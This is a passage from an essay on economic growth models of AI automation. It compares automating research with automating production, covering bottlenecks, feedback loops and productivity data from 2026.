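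Other major results have needed far fewer agents. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model made a large advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 failed ideas before coordinating about 60 subagents. It generated 31 million tokens in total, which would cost about $1,500 at the price Willison used.

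Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes choosing the general approach and then watching Claude pull far ahead near the end. Its timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after its release.

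None of these proofs required a new observation of the physical world, but they drew on a great deal of earlier human mathematics, which the models had learned in training or could look up. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and people are still a bottleneck there. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes a text of about 60,000 pages that people can barely read. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take one person more than three years.

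Drug development is much slower, even when AI finds the drug. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 trials are the large tests that usually come before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. In four years, OpenAI's agents could complete more than 300 projects in a row, each as long as the Navier–Stokes project.

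More resources can shorten a trial only up to a point. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and has to follow each for a year. If 50 hospitals each enrol one patient a month, recruitment takes a year and the whole trial takes two. With 200 hospitals, recruitment takes three months and the trial takes 15. Adding more hospitals can't bring it below a year, and for a rare disease there may not be 600 suitable patients.

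Better research can still produce more successful drugs from the same number of trial patients. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials works and testing each drug takes 1,000 patients, so each successful drug requires 10,000 patients. If AI chose candidates well enough for one in five to work, the same patients would yield twice as many successful drugs. Better selection could at most multiply the number of successful drugs by ten, because even a drug that is certain to work needs a 1,000-patient trial to prove it.

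Researchers could also test more drugs at once if there were enough patients. They might then produce many more treatments each year, even though each one took as long as before. The delay would matter most where researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug. If each trial took three years, they could complete only about six rounds in 20 years.

### What automated laboratories can speed up

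An automated laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments, and sometimes software to choose them. Its simplest advantage is that it can operate day and night. An instrument that people use for 40 hours a week could run for up to 168 and do about four times as much work.

Robots can also carry out many experiments at once, but they can't hurry the biology or chemistry inside them.

| Step | What automation can improve | What still limits the pace |
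|---|---|---|
| Preparing and measuring samples | Speed, accuracy and number of samples | Supply of equipment and materials |
| Growing cells | Number of cultures | How fast the cells divide |
| Testing how materials age | Number of samples and test conditions | How well accelerated ageing matches normal ageing |
| Long-term animal studies | Monitoring and analysis | Months or years of exposure |
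| Trials in patients | Recruitment, record keeping and analysis | Number of patients and length of follow-up |

Suppose a round of cell experiments takes 14 days, including 7 days for the cells to grow. If automation cuts the rest of the work to half a day, the laboratory can run about 49 rounds a year instead of 26. If it also grows 100 times as many cultures in each round, it can run nearly 200 times as many experiments a year, but researchers get less than twice as many chances to learn from one round before planning the next.

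Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by speeding up a process or measuring an early sign of its outcome. Engineers heat a plastic to make it age faster, and doctors may measure lung capacity instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI could discover better early signs, perhaps by finding patterns in old trial data. But to trust a new sign, researchers need evidence that it predicts the outcome. If no past trial recorded both, somebody has to run one long enough to do so.

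Even where automation can multiply experiments, laboratories need more equipment, as in the robot trials described earlier. A biology laboratory would need more incubators, chemicals and floor space. If people still make the equipment and supplies, a shortage of production workers will limit how many physical experiments automated researchers can run.

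## Automating production, alone and together with research

If machines also did the production work, a shortage of production workers would end. The machines could build the incubators, robots and chip factories that automated researchers need. They could also speed up growth without any automated research, because machines that can do every job in a factory can make more machines.

### Machines that build machines

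Suppose machines can do all production work but people still do the research. Trammell and Korinek then treat output as the sum of what machines make and what people make. The number of machines can keep growing much faster than the number of people, so people's share of output soon becomes negligible and output is roughly proportional to A × K. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

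Society invests some of its output in new machines, while some old machines wear out, so

growth rate of K = (share of output invested × A) − (share of machines that wear out)

For example, suppose a machine produces half its own cost in goods each year, society invests 40% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year, and so does output. Growth continues at that rate without new designs or more people. If factories needed human workers, each extra machine per worker would add less output than the last, and growth would die out as replacing worn-out machines took up all investment.

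Better machines make growth accelerate. If human researchers doubled A, growth in this example would rise to 35% a year. If they kept improving A at a steady rate, growth would be double-exponential.

How fast machines could multiply depends heavily on what it costs to replace a worker with one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this rate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, holding technology constant. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing power. An economy that invested a fifth of its output would then grow by about 30% a year. Their formula, ignoring wear on the machines, gives these rates for other costs.

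| Cost of a machine worker | Growth if 20% of output goes into investment | Growth if 40% does |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 300% |

The first row is plausible, because Carlsmith's higher estimates of the brain's computing power would raise the cost about tenfold. Many jobs also require a body. Industrial robots for spot welding cost about $100,000, and adding that to the cost of every machine worker would cut growth from 30% to about 7%. But the price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them.

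*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic. It considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and calculates an annual return of 200%, so the robot pays for itself within six months. If owners put all their earnings into more robots, the number of robots would double in about four months. A 200% return implies that each robot does work worth more than $200,000 a year. The first few robots might, since they could work in existing factories and take over expensive jobs. Millions of later ones would need new factories and would compete with each other for work.

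Production also requires far more machine workers than research does. The 10 million virtual researchers that Nvidia's chips might have supported in early 2026 would roughly double the world's research workforce but add only 6% to a US labour force of 165 million.

### Why the limits on research do not apply

The two conditions that decide the effect of automating research matter little for automating production. A second identical factory is worth as much as the first and doesn't have to wait for the first one's results, so the equation for K needs no duplication exponent.

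An input that grows in step with output can't hold output back either. When the number of factories doubles, so does the experience they generate. Factories that build to a fixed design don't need new information, and engineers who want to improve the design get information much faster than before. With the learning rate typical of aircraft, costs fall by about 1% a year when output grows by 3% a year, and by about 8% when it grows by 30%.

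Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth can explode in their model of data and automation. They first leave out human labour and show that machines alone eventually produce enough output and data for an explosion in finite time, as long as people keep saving more than some minimum share of income. Adding human workers can only make the explosion happen sooner.

Production involves waiting, since machinery has to be built before a factory can use it. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing and getting a working machine reduce growth only slightly in their model. But real economies have never grown at the 30% a year they are considering. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest.

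With technology fixed, all this growth would consist of more of the same goods. An economy with 100 times as many machines couldn't make a drug that nobody had discovered. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this limit would make very fast growth harder if AI couldn't speed up research. But they point out that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over, without any new technology.

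Machines might also become able to make other machines before they can replace people in making consumer goods. The number of machines would then grow quickly, but the effect on consumption would depend on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer industries. Suppose the number of machines grows by 15% a year. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and machines account for a third of the cost of consumer goods, consumption grows by 5% a year. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of workers eventually limits consumption.

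Automating production doesn't necessarily require a breakthrough in robotics, because rising wages can make existing robots worth buying. If a machine can do a job for $400,000 a year and a person does it for $100,000, nobody buys the machine. If wages grow by 2% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper after about 70 years. Automating research could shorten that time, since better technology would raise wages faster and could also reduce the machine's cost. That is one way the exception Trammell and Korinek allow could happen.

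### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Machines can't make more land. To see how much this matters, let α be capital's share, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Output is then

Y ∝ A × K^α

where the remaining share, 1 − α, belongs to inputs whose supply is fixed. A here measures how much the economy gets from the same machines and other inputs, before it builds any more machines. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A plus α times the growth rate of output. Solving for the growth rate of output gives

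long-run growth = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Today labour is the main fixed input, and α is about one third. If machines replace labour, only natural resources remain fixed. Their share of income is below 5%, so α could rise to about 0.95.

| Capital's share | Long-run growth if technology grows by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% |
| 1/2 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

A 5% share for natural resources therefore turns double-exponential growth into exponential growth, but at 20 times the growth rate of technology instead of 1.5 times. If technology didn't improve at all, growth would eventually stop, though not soon. In the earlier example, growth would start at 15% a year and still be about 11% after the number of machines had risen 100-fold.

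The resource share could rise if land or energy became hard to replace. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this in the near future. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Capturing even 1% of that sunlight would allow energy use to rise fiftyfold, which would take more than 20 years at 20% annual growth. Land is a little more limited, since towns and cities already cover about 1.5% of the habitable area.

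These calculations cover only the limits that people have thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu also made a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since farming began, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. From that record, they estimate a roughly 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance that such a limit prevents very fast growth is lower, because known resources leave so much room for growth.

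### Work that only people can do

A more serious obstacle may be jobs that machines can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model GDP as the product of many tasks that are gross complements, so that the weakest links limit the total. Suppose machines do a share m of the tasks and people do the rest. If society spreads its machines and workers evenly over their tasks, output is

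Y = (m × (K/m)^ρ + (1 − m) × (L/(1 − m))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With an unlimited number of machines, the first term disappears and output reaches a maximum of

Y = L × (1 − m)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

At an elasticity of one half, this maximum quadruples each time the number of human tasks halves, because twice as many people can work on each remaining task and half as many tasks limit output. The table shows the maximum relative to an economy in which people do every task.

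| Tasks that only people can do | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 1/2 | Elasticity of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 4 | 11 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 36,000 |

Even severe bottlenecks therefore allow output to rise a great deal, but how fast it rises depends on how quickly machines take over more tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 1% and the elasticity is one half, output grows by 2% a year forever. Machines end up doing nearly everything, but capital's share of income never rises much above one third. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking part of their income on each one, as has happened with food.

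Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model but assume that machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year. Output then grows slowly at first and very quickly at the end. If capital keeps up, maximum output rises fourfold over the first 50 years, or 2.8% a year. In the nine years when the machines' share of tasks goes from 90% to 99%, it rises 100-fold, or about 67% a year.

The two papers reach very different conclusions mainly because they assume different timetables for the last few tasks. Past experience fits the first timetable, since growth and capital's share were roughly steady through most of the twentieth century. People have also kept inventing new kinds of work, so a list of today's jobs may understate how much remains to automate. But as Trammell and Korinek argue, people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities,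 they can do any new task too, and they could take over the last tasks all at once.

### Nine objections to very fast growth

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why AI that can replace most workers might not cause explosive growth, which they define as world economic growth of 30% a year. The growth rate doesn't have to keep rising to meet their definition.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents 30% growth |
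|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are too large for restrictions to last worldwide | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | Current use is far below what is available | Unlikely |
| Automation will be gradual | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
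| Research will be harder than expected | Machine workers can multiply without new technology | Very unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official estimates have shown little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Customers will prefer human providers | Even 10% of tasks would allow a very large rise in output | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | They didn't let society build more workers | Very unlikely |
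| Physical laws limit production | The economy is far from those limits | Very unlikely |

Their historical evidence on regulation is limited. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The fourth objection may deserve more weight than its rating indicates. If companies can't trust AI to make important decisions, people might keep doing a quarter of all tasks. At an elasticity of one third, output could then rise at most eightfold. That would meet the 30% threshold only if the whole increase happened within about eight years, and companies would probably hand over important decisions more slowly than that.

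Several of the objections also depend on how easily tasks can substitute for each other, which is uncertain. If substitution is harder than economists think, regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human providers would all hold growth back more, so Erdil and Besiroglu don't treat the nine objections as independent risks. They consider annual growth of 30% this century about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, and think a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

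### When machines do the research too

Automating production as well strengthens the loop from technology to machines and back to research. Suppose machines do all the research but only part of the production. Output is again proportional to A × K^α. Since capital grows in step with output, it eventually becomes proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting capital in place of N in the research equation gives

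g ∝ A^(λ/(1 − α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above zero, which requires

α > 1 − λ/β

Capital's share has to exceed two thirds if the return ratio is one third, and two fifths, which is not far above today's level, if the ratio is three fifths. The next table shows how the growth rate of technology changes each time technology doubles, using a λ of 0.5 for the lower ratio and 0.6 for the higher one.

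| Capital's share | Return ratio of 1/3 | Return ratio of 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Falls by 41% | Falls by 7% |
| 0.4 | Falls by 37% | Stays the same |
| 2/3 | Stays the same | Rises by 74% |
| 0.8 | Doubles | Quadruples |

Actual acceleration would be slower than in the bottom rows, because building the additional capital takes time. The threshold would be higher if people still did some of the research. If machines contributed only half of the research exponent, capital's share would have to exceed five sixths when the ratio is one third, or seven tenths when it is three fifths.

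With full automation of production and no fixed resources, growth is hyperbolic no matter how quickly research gets harder. Machines multiply exponentially even without better technology, so research input also grows exponentially, which is enough to keep technology improving. Including natural resources with a 5% share changes little, because α stays far above both thresholds. At a return ratio of one third, the resource share would have to reach a third before growth stopped accelerating.

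Fully automating production also makes the parallelization problem less serious. Suppose research could never raise technology by more than 2% a year, however many researchers worked on it. Automating research alone would then leave growth at an ordinary rate. But if machines did all the production, a 2% improvement each year in how fast they copied themselves would make growth double-exponential. If the machines didn't wear out, growth of 20% a year would rise to 40% after 35 years.

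Some historical evidence supports this feedback. For most of human existence, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more food and more ideas. Michael Kremer used a model much like this one, with people in place of machines, to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. The acceleration ended when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. Records of the distant past are poor, though, and other economists credit political and legal institutions.

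Capital's share doesn't necessarily rise as machines take over more work. In the model by Aghion and colleagues with an elasticity of one half, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(m / (1 − m))² × L/K

If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing two thirds, that alone quadruples the ratio. If capital per worker also quadruples, the ratio returns to where it started, because machine-made goods have become much cheaper. Partial automation of production therefore leads to hyperbolic growth only if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset the effect of their growing abundance.

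### Feedback between fields of research

Machines may take over research in some fields long before others, which a single research equation doesn't capture. Davidson and colleagues instead model a network of fields with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field aids research in others, as when AI researchers running on better software design better chips. In the economic loop, progress raises output, which pays for more research.

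A simplified version shows how the loops combine. Suppose research depends on effective computation, which is the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and the number of chips society can afford. If computation rises by 1%, each field eventually improves by a percentage equal to its return ratio times the share of its research that machines do. Growth explodes if these improvements together raise computation by more than another 1%.

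The table uses estimates from earlier sections and assumes that machines do all software research but only 5% of other research.

| Field | Return ratio | Share of research done by machines | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 0.83 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Chips | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy | 1/3 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.10 |

The fields pass the threshold for a sustained explosion only when combined. If software is already close to the threshold, a small amount of automation in other fields can therefore matter a great deal. However, if the true ratio for chips is 2, because other industries produced much of the past improvement, the total is only 0.95, which is below the threshold.

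The full model allows each field to help every other field by a different amount. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects into one measure of the strength of the feedback (the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix). Growth explodes if this measure exceeds 1. They based the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years on recent trends in AI progress.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it isn't a forecast of when that will happen. It also includes 5% automation in other sectors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of automating software research alone. Like the standard research equation, the model is untested at very high growth rates. The technological loop would also be weaker if the parallelization ceiling rose too slowly.

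Bottlenecks weaken the loops the same way they hold down capital's share. If machines do a fixed set of tasks, each increase in computation adds less than the last, because people can't keep up with the remaining tasks. An explosion then requires machines to take over those tasks quickly. As in the production models, much depends on when machines take over the last tasks, which nobody can yet estimate well.

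### How strong the loops are now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure this feedback in AI. It starts with a core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (research gain per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

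Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is the difference between the scores of two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, since a 1% rise in effective computation goes with a gain of about 0.065 points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the 15% threshold mentioned earlier, compared with the roughly 9% that the reports from Anthropic's engineers suggest.

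The threshold could be quite inaccurate. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. If the 9% figure is right, AI progress would then already be sustaining its own acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out the wider economy, where feedback loops are slower. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and generates more data, and both make AI more capable. This could happen even if algorithms never improved. At the 9% figure, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add 0.4 to reach a total of 1. If only the computing power used for training counted, each extra point of capability would have to raise output by about 6%.

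GDP shows no sign of an effect that large. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

The economic loop is already much stronger for a single AI company. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, and investors give them far more to spend than they earn. The limit may be how fast anyone can build data centres, rather than money. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

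## Whether research or production would bring most of the growth

The same chip can run a virtual researcher or a virtual accountant, so once machines can do both kinds of work, people have to choose how to use the chips. Several leaders of AI companies expect the biggest gains to come from research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has written that AI's effect on scientific progress will probably "surpass everything else".

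Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took the opposite view in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development). They agree that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but argue that the same technology would add more if used for ordinary work. Their reasons are that research has contributed little to past growth, that output responds more to labour in general than to research, and that AI able to replace researchers fully could replace most other workers too.

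### How much past growth came from research

Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. More capital per worker accounted for about half of that. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth in output that economists can't trace to more capital or labour.

Erdil and Barnett credit research with half of the 0.8 points. They take the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 0.2 points for privately funded research and add another 0.2 for publicly funded research. Together these make up about 20% of the growth in output per hour. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital has also contributed about five times as much to growth.

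The 20% figure is incomplete because its estimate for private research covers only spillovers, meaning benefits to firms other than the one that paid, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The Bureau's growth accounts also include research under capital, where it adds 0.1 points a year.

The estimate for public research, by contrast, has fallen. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined how productivity responded when Congress changed research budgets. Erdil and Barnett used an early result, which credited public research with a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity. A December 2025 revision lowers this to about a fifth, excluding military research, whose effects Fieldhouse and Mertens could not measure reliably. With both changes, research contributed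 about 0.46 points out of 2.0, or 23%.

The correction for capital is larger. When better technology leads firms to build more machines, growth accounting attributes the extra output to the machines. If capital's share of income is one third, attributing that output to research instead would raise research's share of growth from 23% to about 35%.

Most growth would still have come from sources other than research. But research may have contributed little because society did little of it, not because it was unproductive. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian public research has earned returns of 140% to 210%, and conclude that the government invests far too little in it.

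### Where an extra machine would add most

A 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%. Erdil and Barnett think that 1% more research adds about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. If research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, it would add about 0.3%. Erdil and Barnett add that society spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is more ordinary work to automate.

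That spending figure also means, however, that raising research labour by 1% takes only a twentieth as many machines as raising all labour by 1%. On Erdil and Barnett's own numbers, each of the first machines would therefore add about four times as much output in research as in an average job. This advantage shrinks as machines become plentiful, because diminishing returns set in sooner in research.

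The table applies these numbers to machines that each do the work of one person. It sets today's output to 1 and holds capital constant.

| Machines added, relative to today's workforce | All in production | All in research, if 1% more adds 0.12% | All in research, if 1% more adds 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
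| 100 times | 16 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

With the lower figure for research, production becomes the better use once there are about three quarters as many machines as there are workers today, but with the higher figure this doesn't happen until there are 18 times as many machines as workers today.

These results assume that past returns would hold for increases far beyond any on record. If researchers could productively use only ten times today's effort, the research columns would stop at 1.3 and 2.0, and machines equal to less than half the workforce would be enough to reach that limit. Research also takes longer to have an effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens find clear productivity gains only 8 to 15 years after an increase in research budgets. Much of the benefit also goes to other firms, so a company has less reason to use its AI for research than the value to society would justify.

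However, GDP leaves out some of the value of research. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by an economics editor, raises the possibility that better health will matter more to people than faster growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, values a life at $10 million, which means that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. At that value, a new $500 drug that lowered everyone's risk of dying next year by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 to each person, but GDP would include little more than the $500. This is a good reason to value research more highly than GDP does, though doing so doesn't make growth faster.

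### Which work AI will take over first

To test the idea that research is mostly thinking, Erdil and Barnett looked up medical scientists in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. They judged that 6 of the 14 tasks listed, such as writing grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needs physical presence or skilled use of a computer over long projects.

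They conclude that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. When AI does speed up science, much of the help may come from automating work other than research, such as building the equipment that experiments need.

The sorting depends on judgement, and a task that needs more than abstract reasoning may still not require a physical body. For example, Erdil and Barnett put planning and directing medical studies in the "no" column, but an AI agent could do much of that at a computer. Medical science is also an unfavourable example for the other side, whose best case is research on AI software. That work is done on computers by expensive staff, and AI companies know it first-hand. A researcher, unlike a surgeon, can also fail many times and still be valuable for one good idea. Companies therefore have reasons to automate AI research before many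 simpler, lower-paid jobs.

Events in 2026 don't clearly fit either order. AI solved famous problems in mathematics while people still did most ordinary work. But in a survey of 1,106 employed adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers reported that AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Mathematics is also a tiny part of research, so we can't infer much about medicine or robotics from its early automation.

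### How research could bring forward the automation of production

Even if most of the growth eventually comes from ordinary work, its timing may depend on research. In the earlier example, wages growing by 2% a year made a $400,000 machine worth buying after about 70 years. If automated research raised wage growth to 4% and cut the machine's cost by 10% a year, the machine would be worth buying in less than 10 years. If these faster changes lasted only 5 years before the old trends returned, it would be worth buying in under 40 years.

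From then on, machines could multiply without further research. Growth accounting would attribute most of the growth to capital, although research had brought it forward by decades. Erdil and Barnett could then be right that production brought most of the growth, even if their opponents were right that research started it.

Unlike an explosion, this route doesn't require a return ratio above 1, because research only has to make robots good and cheap enough once. But the parallelization ceiling does have to be well above today's effort in robotics and related fields. With a λ of 0.75, a tenfold increase in useful effort would fit 50 years of progress at today's pace into about 9 years. If useful effort could only double, the same progress would take about 30 years.

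The condition about inputs may be harder to meet. Robots improve partly through prototypes and failures in use, and a burst confined to AI software would not supply that experience. If it grew only as fast as the economy, research would slow in the fields that could automate production. But robots are a new product, so experience with them could grow much faster. A fleet that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, and it could start small enough to have little effect on GDP for most of that time.

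### Why automating both might still be slow

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. A machine takes over a task when it becomes cheaper than a person. Society spends a fixed share of output on research, which improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output.

Growth speeds up, but slowly. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that output per person would be 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. Their March draft lowered these gains to 3% and 13%, and Jones gave 4% and 15% in a talk in May.

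The slowness comes mainly from the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. The January draft used an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and the March draft used 0.3. To show how much this matters, they ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

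(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The last column would be higher if the people whom AI replaced moved into the remaining jobs, which the formula doesn't allow.

How fast machines take over tasks matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT to go through lists of tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main scenario, machines at first take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve the human share in about 41 years.

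In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The human share initially falls by 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in 17 years. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the version that Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

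The total feedback again has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. Its strength is 0.95 in the main scenario and 2.06 in the faster one. Slightly faster automation would therefore push the main scenario above 1, but this might make little difference for a long time. In a simplified version of the model, an economy that starts with 2% growth and a feedback strength of 1.2 takes 250 years to explode.

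The model is less informative about automating research alone, because a single process automates both research and production, so research can never be automated faster than production. Jones and Tonetti also set the return ratio to one third and λ to 1, which optimistically assumes that parallel work never overlaps. Their assumption about inputs is pessimistic, since research runs on a share of output and gains nothing extra when computing becomes cheap.

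Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, objects that past automation is a poor guide because general-purpose AI is new, and the data end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In this view, the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do every job that growth depends on, because people are no longer the weak links.

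That conclusion follows if such robots arrive, but the forecast date is doubtful because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The slow progress of self-driving cars is another reason to doubt early dates. Driverless vehicles completed a well-known desert race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

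### What the figures show in late 2026

AI's clearest effect on US output so far has come from building data centres. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Imports of chips and other AI goods offset part of the gain. The government raised its first estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

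This growth doesn't support either side, because a new data centre adds to GDP during construction, before the AI inside has done any research or other work.

Productivity is a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows output per hour rising at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the rise over the whole year was 2.4%. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

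Some economists think the gains from AI have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that firms are entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In this view, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, and the gains come later.

Total factor productivity gives less support to this view. It rose by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and its growth had slowed for two years in a row. The 2025 rate matches the average for 1988 to 2022. This measure is more informative here than output per hour because it excludes gains from giving workers more computers.

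The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) compared industries between late 2023 and mid-2025. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, and differences in AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in that growth. But they accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the pickup in national productivity growth since the 2010s. The comparison can't show that AI caused the faster growth, because firms in thriving industries may adopt new technology sooner.

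So far, the economy looks more like Jones and Tonetti's main scenario than their faster one, in which growth exceeds 4% from the start. But capable AI agents are very new, and both scenarios start in 2020, so the faster one could still describe growth in a later period.

Neither Erdil and Barnett nor their opponents can conclude much from the productivity figures yet. If research takes 8 to 15 years to raise productivity, even a huge increase in research in 2026 would barely affect the figures before the mid-2030s. The effects of AI doing ordinary work should appear sooner. If total factor productivity is still growing by 0.8% a year once most workers give much of their work to AI, that would be strong evidence against large gains from broad automation, but only weak evidence against large gains from research.
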